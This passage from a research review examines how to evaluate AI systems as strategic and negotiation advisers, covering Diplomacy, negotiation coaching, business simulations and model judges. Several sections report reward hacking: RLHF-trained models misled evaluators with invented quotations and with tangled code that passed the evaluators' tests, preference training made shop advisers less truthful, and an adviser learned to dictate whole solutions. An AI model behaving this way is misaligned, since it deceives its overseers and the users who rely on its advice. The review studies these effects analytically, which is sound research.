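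For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and one trained on judgements of answers about stories. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests that imitated how the evaluators checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluator error, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
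|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set.

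Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. They found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the stories. The model being trained usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the main thing left to improve was persuasive writing.

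Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They restored the full text, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the other two rewards.

Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text for the original result. But in one of their own checks, they cut the stories again and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference. The original paper's first author told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking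 the arguments.

The dispute leaves the shopping results largely intact. The shop's adviser could see the product table, so it could have learned to tell the truth. The evaluator lacked the facts, but so does a real customer at the end of a conversation with a shop's chatbot. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice. They doubt only that we can learn much from the original experiment about training on paid annotators' judgements. Anyone who suspects reward hacking should therefore check what the model and its judges could see during training.

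### How far the shopping results reach

No other group seems to have repeated the hindsight experiment, on these models or newer ones. *Machine Bullshit* tested the same trained models, so it adds detail to the finding but doesn't independently confirm it. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B date from 2023 and 2024 and are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. A more capable adviser might be more honest to begin with, or better at finding claims that customers cannot check.

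Some evidence suggests that the effects carry over to other tasks. On a test of spotting false statements in answers to questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate satisfaction in the shop, but was 58% after hindsight training. The differences were smaller on most of the other tests.

The more serious limit is that nobody in the shop responds to the customer's decision. The customer's choice doesn't change whether a television has 8K resolution. But a house seller may take a low offer as an insult or as a reason to negotiate, so an adviser can describe the house accurately and still recommend a bad offer. The shopping results show that preference training can make an adviser less truthful about facts it knows, but they cannot show whether it makes an adviser better or worse at predicting how other people will react.

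### Base and tuned models in strategic games

Few studies compare a base model with its preference-tuned version in strategic games. The two most relevant ones measure how models play or how well they predict people, not what happens to someone who takes their advice. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the preference stage. It covers seven families of open models, each available as a base model, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds in games where cooperation helps the group but often hurts the individual. The players could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

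Seeing the longer history made the tuned models less cooperative. Averaged over six games with two choices each, cooperation fell by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the versions trained on demonstrations and 10.9 in the final versions. Most of the change came from training on demonstrations. The final stage added 2.8 points to the average fall, but the 95% interval runs from a fall 6.9 points larger to one 1.2 points smaller, so it may have added nothing. One of the seven models, DeepSeekMath, used GRPO rather than preference training in its final stage.

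Cooperating less can also be a sound strategy. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time and the final versions about 10%. The final versions earned fewer points as a result because the players were all copies of the same model, but their caution would have been sensible against a partner who exploits generosity. The base models' average rate also hardly changed when the benefit to others fell from 2.4 times what the giver gave up to 1.1 times, which looks more like random choice than a considered willingness to cooperate.

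Game length can even reverse the comparison. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to bear a cost so that everyone benefits. The final versions volunteered 2.7 points more often than the versions trained on demonstrations in single decisions, but 7.3 points less often in repeated play. The gap moved in the same direction in all seven families.

*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), by contrast, describes a model trained on economic problems using GRPO with a task reward instead of a preference reward. In a sample game, the trained model listed the possible sequences of moves and worked backwards from the end, while the version trained only on demonstrations reasoned informally about the payoffs. This comparison is qualitative, and a model can use game theory vocabulary without playing any better. However, the researchers also report higher win rates in unfamiliar games.

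An adviser also has to predict what the other side will do, and tuning seems to have a larger effect on this. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated matrix games. They measured how closely the probability a model gave each choice tracked what people chose. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

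In one-shot games, the tuned version won 57 of 71 comparisons. Within bargaining games, tuned models led 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models led 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning pulls predictions towards how people ought to behave. This helps predict simple, isolated decisions, but people who deal with each other over several rounds also retaliate, bluff and return favours.

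If this carries over to advice, a tuned adviser could be good at suggesting an opening offer but poor at predicting how an irritated seller will react to the third. The evidence for this is indirect. Most of the tuned models had learned from both demonstrations and preferences, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training. The researchers also read each prediction from the probabilities of the model's next word, without letting it reason first. Repeating the test with reasoning allowed would show whether tuned models have lost the ability to predict people or just fail to use it when they answer without reasoning.

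## Testing the model as an adviser to another player

When a model advises another player instead of bargaining for itself, that player controls every move from the opening offer to the deal. The player has to understand the model's recommendation, choose to follow it, and then continue from the position it creates. Advice from a model that bargains well for itself can fail at any of these steps.

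CICERO often wins at Diplomacy but has limited influence over human players. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between CICERO and people from Diplomacy forums. CICERO held 59% of the seats and won 20 of the games. Before each round of conversation, the human players entered the moves they intended to make. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if their final moves included a suggested move that wasn't in this plan. Suggestions from other people persuaded players 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for suggestions from CICERO. Distrust may explain some of the difference, because players could usually tell which opponents were CICERO. Rivals also have reasons to mislead, so people might listen more to an adviser on their own side.

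### Moves the advisee cannot follow up

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) points out that chess players who copy a computer's move often don't know how to continue. It studies the problem with "hand and brain", a form of team chess in which a strong "brain" names the type of piece to move and a weaker "hand" picks the move. The hand was Maia, a program that imitates fairly weak human players. When the brain was a version of Maia that could look ahead, the team scored about 60% of the points against a team led by Leela, a superhuman chess program. That version scored only 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess. Plain Maia did not beat Leela in the brain's role, so being weak was not enough. The hand had to move the named type of piece, so the experiment tests whether a partner can follow up a suggestion, not whether they would accept it.

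Following good advice only some of the time can be worse than ignoring it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give an example with two decisions in a row. The advisee's usual plan earns 0.5. The recommended plan earns 0.55, but its first step leads to an unfamiliar position in which the advisee's usual habits are disastrous. If the advisee follows each recommendation with probability θ, the average return is

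0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

Someone who follows half the recommendations (θ = 0.5) earns 0.275, and the advice helps only if θ is above 95%. The earlier formula for advice value, uptake times the improvement from following the advice, gives a gain of 0.025 at θ = 0.5 because it treats the advice as a single decision. A buyer could have the same problem after making a very low opening offer on an adviser's recommendation, then returning to a habit of never raising an offer by much.

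### PHOLUS, an adviser for Diplomacy

Gu and colleagues called their CICERO-based adviser PHOLUS. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. They score by controlling marked territories called supply centres. PHOLUS updated its suggested moves and messages each time the player sent a message. The researchers ran twelve games with 41 players, some of them complete novices, for a total of 1,070 player turns. Each turn, they randomly assigned each player to one of four settings: no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both.

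| Players | Suggested moves | Accepted | Suggested messages | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

These rates probably understate the influence of the advice. Players often put suggested messages in their own words before sending them. Some veterans said the suggested moves often matched their own, so they had nothing to accept. If each update counted as a new suggestion, a player who saw three versions and accepted the last would have an acceptance rate of a third.

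Gu and colleagues therefore also compared the advice with the moves that players entered. Let x be the player's set of moves and y the recommended set, which has the same number of moves. Then

agreement = (number of moves in both x and y) / (number of moves in x),

and equivalence is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. A player with four units who gives three of them the recommended orders has an agreement of 0.75 and an equivalence of 0. Among novices, agreement averaged 80% at the start of a turn and equivalence averaged 46%. By the end of the turn, they had fallen by 10% and 8%.

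Gu and colleagues conclude that novices did not follow the advice blindly. But the 80% agreement does not show how much novices relied on the advice, because they might have chosen many of the same moves anyway. PHOLUS also kept revising its suggestions, so part of the later fall in agreement may come from changes in the advice. A useful baseline would be how often novices' moves matched suggestions that PHOLUS computed but did not show them.

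To find out whether the advice helped, the researchers fitted a linear regression to the number of supply centres that a player gained or lost each turn. The regression controlled for the player's country, the player's experience and the number of turns so far. The coefficient was about −0.05 for no advice, negative for advice on messages alone, slightly positive for advice on moves alone, and highest for advice on both.

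Each setting has its own coefficient, so the effect of going without advice is the difference between two coefficients, such as the one for no advice and the one for both kinds. The −0.05 coefficient alone does not measure this effect. The regression also penalises large coefficients, which tends to shrink the differences. Small effects can still matter in a long game, because the average player had 26 turns and 0.05 supply centres per turn adds up to 1.3.

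The negative coefficient for messages alone fits CICERO's poor record at persuasion, and reading suggestions also uses up part of a ten-minute turn. However, the coefficient could easily be due to chance. If a player's total typically changes by about one centre per turn, the difference between two settings with about 270 turns each has a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the coefficient for no advice.

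### Problems with assigning advice turn by turn

A good move often helps in later turns. Suppose advice adds 0.2 centres in the turn it is given and another 0.2 in the next turn, whatever setting that next turn has. Three-quarters of all turns follow a turn with advice, so turns without advice still gain 0.15 on average, and turns with advice gain 0.35. Comparing the two kinds of turn gives a benefit of 0.2, but a player who had advice every turn would gain about 0.4 per turn more than a player who never had any.

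Turn-by-turn assignment can also make advice look harmful because it regularly leaves players halfway through a plan that they did not devise and may not understand, similar to the example with two decisions. A real adviser would usually still be available for the next move.

The 1,070 turns are not independent either, because they come from 41 players who were often competing with one another. One player's gain is often another's loss, so good advice to one player can hurt the results of a rival who gets no advice that turn. Differences in skill distort the comparison between settings less, since each player can experience all four. They matter much more for the claim that PHOLUS brings novices up to the level of veterans, which depends on the number of people in each group.

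### Where people set advice aside

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, where each person privately valued the colours differently. Every group played three games in random order, with one kind of help available throughout each game. An adviser proposed moves in one game, a coach commented on moves that players had drafted in another, and a delegate could move on a player's behalf in the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash played all three roles, and players chose each turn whether to use it.

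Players consulted the adviser on 54.9% of their offers and sent 70.6% of its suggestions unchanged, so the model wrote about 39% of all offers in full. They consulted the coach on 43.4% of their offers but revised only 30.5% of those drafts, or about 13% of all offers. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time after consulting the coach.

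Neither the adviser nor the coach produced a detectable gain over groups that played without AI in an earlier study. The delegate raised the group's total gain by 8.4% of the maximum possible, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhu and colleagues argue that people filtered out the model's better offers when they could. Participants still favored the adviser for future games, with 44% preferring it and only 19% preferring the delegate.

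The estimates are too imprecise to settle this. All-AI groups had beaten human groups by only 0.058. The estimated effect of the adviser is 0.006, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.08, so people may have captured all of the model's advantage or none of it. Players used the delegate for only about half their offers, yet its estimated effect is larger than the model's entire advantage, so luck probably inflated that estimate.

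### A negotiation coach and its users' ratings

Coaching can also take place between negotiations, so that the advisee later has to act alone. Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, built a coach that uses GPT-4 and GPT-4o to look for eight mistakes, which they defined with help from negotiation instructors. One is a weak opening offer. If the seller has asked for S and the buyer's target price is T, the buyer's first offer O should satisfy

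(S + O) / 2 ≤ T.

If the seller asks for $14,000 and the buyer's target is $12,000, the buyer should offer $10,000 or less. ACE explains each mistake and rewrites the buyer's message.

In the main experiment, 374 people negotiated with a chatbot, first to buy a used car and then to rent a flat for the summer. After the first negotiation, 119 received feedback from ACE, 129 received general suggestions from GPT-4, and 126 received no feedback. Nobody had help during the second negotiation. Participants then rated how much they had improved.

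| Feedback | Average car price | Average rent | Perceived improvement (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | $12,891 | $7,528 | 4.34 |
| General suggestions | $12,889 | $7,751 | 4.19 |
| None | $12,948 | $7,827 | 4.17 |

With the two prices on a common scale, only the ACE group improved significantly from the first negotiation to the second, by 0.38 standard deviations.

The ratings barely distinguished useful from useless coaching. People without feedback, whose results had not improved, still rated their improvement 4.17 out of 5, and those given general suggestions rated theirs only 0.02 higher. The differences among the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The ACE group did better than the group without feedback by 0.54 standard deviations on the rent, but by only 0.27 on perceived improvement. An evaluator who relied on the ratings would therefore need about four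 times as many people to detect the difference. Assuming roughly normal distributions, a randomly chosen ACE user would give a higher rating than someone without feedback only about 57% of the time.

The gain in price also needs a caveat, because the chatbot may have given in too easily. Its instructions set a minimum rent of $7,500, and the tenant's budget was $8,100. If every deal had fallen between these limits, prices averaging $7,528 could have a standard deviation of at most about $127. The reported standard deviation is $659, so the chatbot must often have accepted less than its minimum, unless some recorded prices are wrong. ACE may have taught people to keep pushing when a human landlord would have walked away.

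The general suggestions had helped when the buyer was a language model. Shea and colleagues simulated 200 negotiations, half of them with the suggestions, and the model's average price for the car was $12,788 with them and $12,984 without. Coaching can therefore appear useful in tests on a simulated advisee even when it does nothing for people.

### When the advisee is another model

Advice between models also matters in its own right, because a small model can advise a larger one that users cannot retrain. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reward an adviser according to how well the advisee does. On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right by itself, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. The untrained adviser made the results worse, so the presence of an adviser cannot by itself explain the improvement.

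*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to advice in the middle of a task. The advisee, which training never changes, begins a task and stops at a randomly chosen step. The adviser writes 16 alternative pieces of advice for that position, and the advisee continues once from each. Advice scores 1 if the advisee succeeds at the task and 0 if it fails, so no one has to label advice as good or bad. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the advantage formula from GRPO gives each successful piece of advice +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

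The researchers trained a small adviser, Qwen3-4B, with another copy of the same model as the advisee. They then tested it with three other advisees on questions that require evidence from several passages. For comparison, they used Kimi K3, a much larger model, as an adviser without special training.

| Advisee | Success alone | With Kimi K3 as adviser | With the trained 4B adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
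| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.4% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Kimi K3 was far better than Qwen3-4B at answering the questions itself, but it was the worse adviser for every advisee. It even lowered the success rate of another copy of itself. The trained adviser's advantage was much smaller when advisees had to search Wikipedia, and it raised the success rates of the three new advisees on that task by only 0.8 to 6.2 percentage points.

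In web research and customer-service tasks that were not part of the training, the advisees followed most of the advice exactly or in part. The most useful advice depended on the advisee. In web research, Qwen3-4B tended to stop too early and gained most when the adviser told it to search for something specific. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence and gained most when the adviser told it to answer. The advisees decided when to ask for help and the adviser decided what to recommend, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of each kind of advice. Randomly assigning "search more" or "answer now" at the same point in a task would isolate that effect.

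The timing of the advice also mattered. In one test on the questions with supplied passages, Qwen3-4B succeeded 17.8% of the time when advised at the third step and 30.9% when advised at the fourth. An evaluator who tested only the third step would have concluded that the adviser was harmful.

Rewarding an adviser for the advisee's success can also train it to make the advisee's decisions. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained an adviser on mathematics problems, it increasingly wrote out whole solutions for the advisee to copy. The adviser earns the maximum reward if the advisee always copies a correct solution, whereas an advisee given only a hint can still make mistakes. An adviser to a buyer could similarly learn to dictate every offer. This might work well if the buyer is a model that follows instructions, but people who like to make their own decisions may follow only some of them.

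None of the tasks in these two projects has an opponent who profits from the advisee's mistakes. The projects offer a method for training strategic advisers but little evidence that it would work in a negotiation.

### A procedure for testing an adviser

Comparisons between advisers should use the same kind of advisee. A model advisee should keep the same version and instructions throughout, while human advisees should come from the same pool and have the same time limit. Advisers should also give their advice at the same points in each game. Testing several kinds of advisee, and reporting the results for each separately, would show whether the advice suits only some of them.

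The evaluator should then randomly assign the type of advice for a whole game, so that its delayed effects count and nobody loses their adviser halfway through a plan. If the buyer's gain has a standard deviation of 11.2, as in the earlier table of four negotiations, the evaluator needs about 220 games per group for an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 3. A model advisee can start each game with no memory of the last, but people remember what they have learned, as the ACE results show. Each person should therefore stay in one group, and the analysis should treat each person as one unit.

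One group should have a placebo adviser, whose messages match the real advice in length, tone and delay but have nothing to do with the position. Wongkamjan and colleagues did something similar when CICERO played against itself, with some copies sending random messages from old games. Copies that could send only messages about game actions finished with just 0.2 more supply centres than the copies sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). In a negotiation, a reminder to think about one's limit would be a safer placebo than a random price, which could do harm. A group with no adviser is still needed, because the placebo may distract people or prompt them to think harder. If buyers gain 20 on average with no adviser, 22 with the placebo and 25 with real advice, the total benefit is 5, and the content of the advice accounts for 3 of it.

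Finally, every player should record their intended move before any advice appears. If a buyer plans to offer 90, the adviser recommends 70 and the buyer offers 75, then

shift towards the advice = (90 − 75) / (90 − 70) = 0.75.

The evaluator needs the same record from the other groups, because stating a plan may itself change what people do. The evaluator can also generate real advice for each position in those groups and keep it hidden. Suppose 30% of the players who see the advice switch to a recommended move they had not planned, and 12% of those who never see it make the same switch. The advice then accounts for the difference of 18 percentage points.

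## Judging strategic advice when no payoff can be computed

A company choosing between two markets will usually enter only one, so nobody learns how the other would have gone. Without payoffs to compare, an evaluator has to judge the recommendation itself. A good first check is whether it depends on the company at all.

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven leading models seven business dilemmas with two options each, and put every dilemma to every model 50 times. One dilemma was whether a company should charge more for a distinctive product or compete on cost with a standard one. Two others were whether to replace staff with AI or use AI to help them, and whether to put this quarter's earnings or the long term first. The remaining four concerned central or local control, competing or collaborating,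 radical or gradual innovation, and exploring new markets or getting more out of existing ones.

The models overwhelmingly favoured making a distinctive product, helping staff and focusing on the long term. They differed much from one another only on exploring new markets. The researchers call such answers "trendslop" because they follow management fashion instead of the case at hand.

They then ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5 with different wording. For the choices about the product and about staff, no change of wording made the favoured answer even 2% less likely. For the other five, wording moved the answers by 22% on average, either towards or away from the favoured option. Most of that came from the order of the options. Swapping them made the favoured answer 19% less likely.

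Another 15,000 trials varied the kind of company, from technology start-ups to banks, hospitals and charities, and the amount of detail, from a one-line description to a full scenario. These changes moved the answers by only 11% on average, again in both directions. The order of two options may matter more than the kind of company, although the two averages may not cover the same dilemmas.

Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral result, which is an odd standard for advice because a sound adviser asked the same question 50 times should give the same answer each time. Distinctive products may also be a better choice than low costs for most companies. And the article describes the low-cost option as accepting "price-taker status", which hardly fits Walmart and Costco, its own examples of success through low costs. If the prompts used that wording, it made the option easy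 to reject.

The trials with different companies are better evidence. They show that the models respond weakly to context, but they don't show how often the advice was wrong, because the article does not identify the companies for which the unfashionable option was right.

### Changing the fact that should decide the case

An evaluator can measure such errors by writing pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. Suppose a coffee roaster entering a new city can sell either 10,000 bags of premium coffee at a margin of $6 a bag or 40,000 bags of cheap coffee at a margin of $2 a bag. Cheap coffee earns $80,000 and premium $60,000. In the second version of the case, a large rival will match any low price, which cuts the margin on cheap coffee to $1 a bag and its profit to $40,000. The recommendation should switch to premium coffee.

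Real cases seldom come with such neat margins, but the test does not need them. Specialists only have to agree, before they see any model's answer, on which option each version favours. That is much easier than estimating the profit from either. The evaluator can then calculate

sensitivity = P(recommends premium when premium is right) − P(recommends premium when cheap is right).

A model that recommends premium coffee in 95% of cases where it is the right choice and 85% of cases where it is the wrong one has a sensitivity of 0.10, the difference between the two rates. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the model's accuracy is 55%. On a test that contained only cases favouring premium coffee, it would score 95%.

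Other pairs should differ only in a fact that does not matter, such as the founder's home town, and the recommendations should barely change. Some irrelevant facts should be prominent. Otherwise a model could learn to pass by reversing its answer whenever something in the case stands out, which would be reward hacking. Each case should also appear with its options in both orders.

The evaluator can also change the fact gradually. In the coffee example, the recommendation should switch when the margin on cheap coffee falls below $1.50. A model that switches at $1.90 or only at $0.50 responds to the right fact but gives it the wrong weight.

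Passing such a test shows that a model can use a decisive fact when given one, but clients often leave such facts out. A harder version omits the sentence about the rival and checks whether the model asks how competitors will react.

### A simulated business

A simulation can supply the result that a real decision lacks. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 models run Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation that teaches innovation. The player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the model received sales figures, customer preferences and market news, and replied with 14 numbers that set forecasts, prices and research budgets for both products.

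Sales of the established battery fall around the fourth year, and good management can only soften the drop. Supercapacitor sales grow rapidly only after several years of steady investment. A player who ignores the supercapacitor usually ends with a profitable but shrinking company, while one who invests heavily in it too early runs out of money. The simulation also ends early for a player who makes losses three years in a row or whose sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year.

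Allen and McDonald score three results: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year (which they leave out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice). They rescale each one,

rescaled result = (result − lowest result in any run) / (highest result in any run − lowest result in any run),

and average the three. A run with the highest profit of all (1.0), a revenue of 0.2 and no supercapacitor sales (0) would score 0.40. A run with 0.6 on all three would score 0.60. The score has no meaning outside the set of runs that produced it, because one new extreme run would change everyone's.

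Scores rose with each generation of models and then fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did far worse than a group of 249 MBA students. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all above the students' average. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored below it, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which the researchers added in December 2025. Most of the 13 open models scored much lower than the commercial ones. The students had been taking a course on this kind of problem and played unsupervised, so their average is only a rough reference point.

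Release date does not fully explain the decline. The versions of o3 and o4-mini tested have the same release date, yet o4-mini came second and o3 did poorly. The lighter reasoning models tended to do better than the heavier ones. These results are not evidence about the models of late 2026.

The weaker group made good profits from the old battery and neglected the new technology. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on it, citing long lead times and a poor fit with the current market. This choice lowers the score sharply. Across the models' runs, total revenue and final supercapacitor revenue had a 0.76 correlation, so the score in effect counts growth almost twice and profit once. Allen and McDonald warn that the score depends on the weights.

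The instructions also did not specify the goal, so a model that reasonably assumed the aim was profit lost points. When the researchers told the models to emphasise the emerging technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. Others, such as o3-mini, got worse because they overspent on the new product and lost their jobs sooner. Misreading the goal can therefore explain only part of the models' weakness, but telling them the actual scoring rule would have been a cleaner test.

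### Masking a familiar case

Teaching notes for Back Bay Battery are available online, and a model that has memorized them could win without any strategic reasoning. Allen and McDonald therefore renamed everything, including the company, which became "EnergyCo", and the supercapacitor, which became the "Quantum Storage Cell". They also reworded the opening briefing.

They tested the disguise on six models. When asked how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched the teaching materials. When asked about the EnergyCo simulation, none gave useful advice, and four described a simulation that does not exist. This shows that the new name does not trigger the memory, but a model might still recognise the case from the full briefing, which still describes an energy company with an old product, a new one and eight years to choose between them. A stronger check would be to show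 the models that briefing and ask what it resembles. However, memory is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because recognising the case should have helped the newer models.

### What a simulation score validates

A high score shows that a model can plan over several years, with delayed results and a limited budget, in the market the designers wrote. One designer, Clayton Christensen, developed the theory of disruptive innovation, and in his simulation the disruptive technology always succeeds if the player funds it well. In reality, many promising technologies never succeed. If the supercapacitor had failed in the simulation, GPT-5 might have won by being cautious.

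The remedy is the same as for the coffee roaster. A second version of the simulation could make the new technology fail and include signs of this in the market news. A model that uses those signs would do well in both versions, while one that always favors new technology or always favors old would do well in only one.

In their work on trendslop, Romasanta and colleagues found that ChatGPT often recommended both options when it was not forced to choose, and they advise managers to treat such answers as a warning sign. But in the Back Bay Battery simulation, the best strategy is usually to do both, with the old product paying for the new one. A mixed recommendation is empty if it avoids the trade-off, but not if it states how much money each product should get and when that split should change.

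Even if the score is sound, the simulation has two gaps. Rivals appear only as news and falling prices, so it barely tests whether a model can predict how others will respond. The models also ran the company themselves instead of advising someone who did.

### Human ratings

Allen and McDonald also describe an earlier field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. On a business case with a correct answer, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find it, yet their write-ups were rated higher for quality. Ratings can reflect polish as well as substance, so an evaluator needs to know what affects them before trusting them.

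Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked 161 teachers, coaches, counsellors and people in similar jobs to rate replies to posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. For each post, they saw two popular human replies and one each from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without labels. They rated each reply from 1 to 7 on effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness, fit to the person, sycophancy, and their willingness to ask the same source again, then ranked the four replies.

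Both models beat the human replies, and the older GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on every scale except sycophancy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that better benchmark scores need not bring better advice. The conclusion is sensible, but the gap between the two models is weak evidence for it. Raters ranked the two models' replies about equally for overall quality (t = −0.46), and chance could explain GPT-4o's lead in the rankings for long-term benefit (t = 1.78).

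Length may also have influenced the ratings. In a follow-up, the researchers instructed a language model to improve the top human replies from 25 of the posts by making small edits. The originals averaged 113 words, GPT-4o's replies 191, and the edited human replies 317. Another set of edits, which followed suggestions from the first group of raters, averaged 120. The follow-up compared four kinds of edited reply, including two based on GPT-4o's advice. The 317-word version ranked best overall and the 120-word version ranked last. The longer replies may have contained better advice, but this design can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

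The ranking also depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked about benefit over the coming months instead of overall quality, an edited GPT-4o reply replaced the 317-word reply in first place. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) builds its evaluation around this distinction. Raters ranked replies once by what the person would want now and once by what would help them make progress, even if it was less comforting.

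The study began with a problem much like trendslop. A language model labelled replies to 1,280 Reddit posts, and it classed between 91% and 99.8% of the replies from three leading models as supportive reassurance, compared with 46% of popular human replies. Training a small model to imitate the human replies made its advice far more varied, but raters ranked the trained versions above the original only about a quarter of the time. Much of the new variety was harshness or bad reassurance. Making a model's answers more varied therefore does not fix trendslop unless the answers vary with the relevant facts.

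The researchers got better results with a more careful method. They had the model write its own replies, kept those whose approach resembled a human's, and then rewarded quality. In a test with 159 raters, this model beat the original 49.5% of the time on what the person would want now and 56.3% of the time on longer-term help, a difference of 6.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0). An evaluator who asked only what the person would want now would have seen no improvement.

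Answers to the second question are still forecasts, because the raters were judging other people's problems and never learned what happened next, unlike the shoppers who gave hindsight ratings after seeing what they had bought. Ratings can also rise while people's behaviour stays the same.

### Model judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly ask a language model to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Choosing a research project is like choosing a market because the result comes late and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

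Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, with four researchers on each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise this agreement overall, and agreement reached 68% only among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues built their test from these high-confidence judgements, and kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

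This left 92 pairs, on which an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the other 18 models scored within the range of chance. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it rated the proposals one at a time.

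Two biases explain some of the failures. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

Other studies find model judges about as good as people. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from six AI systems. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Ideas from six systems probably differ more in quality than TASTE's proposals, which all came from one system, and large differences are easier to see.

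Such comparisons can also flatter the model. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between two experts, and of 0.51 to 0.59 between its three best model judges and the average of the two experts. An average is less noisy than a single rater, so it is easier to agree with. If two raters correlate at r, a third of the same quality should correlate with their average at

r / √((1 + r) / 2),

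which for r = 0.56 is 0.63. By that standard, the model judges are somewhat worse than another expert.

Agreement between models cannot replace agreement with people. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 on 90 items, while two people, one of them not an expert, reached 0.17. An evaluator who compared only the models would have thought the labels fairly reliable.

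Model judges can also favour proposals from systems built on their own family of models. *IdeaScientist* measured this bias and found it negligible for one Qwen model and larger for a Claude model, so an evaluator can test for it before choosing a judge. A company should run this test before asking a model to choose between that model's own market plan and a consultant's.

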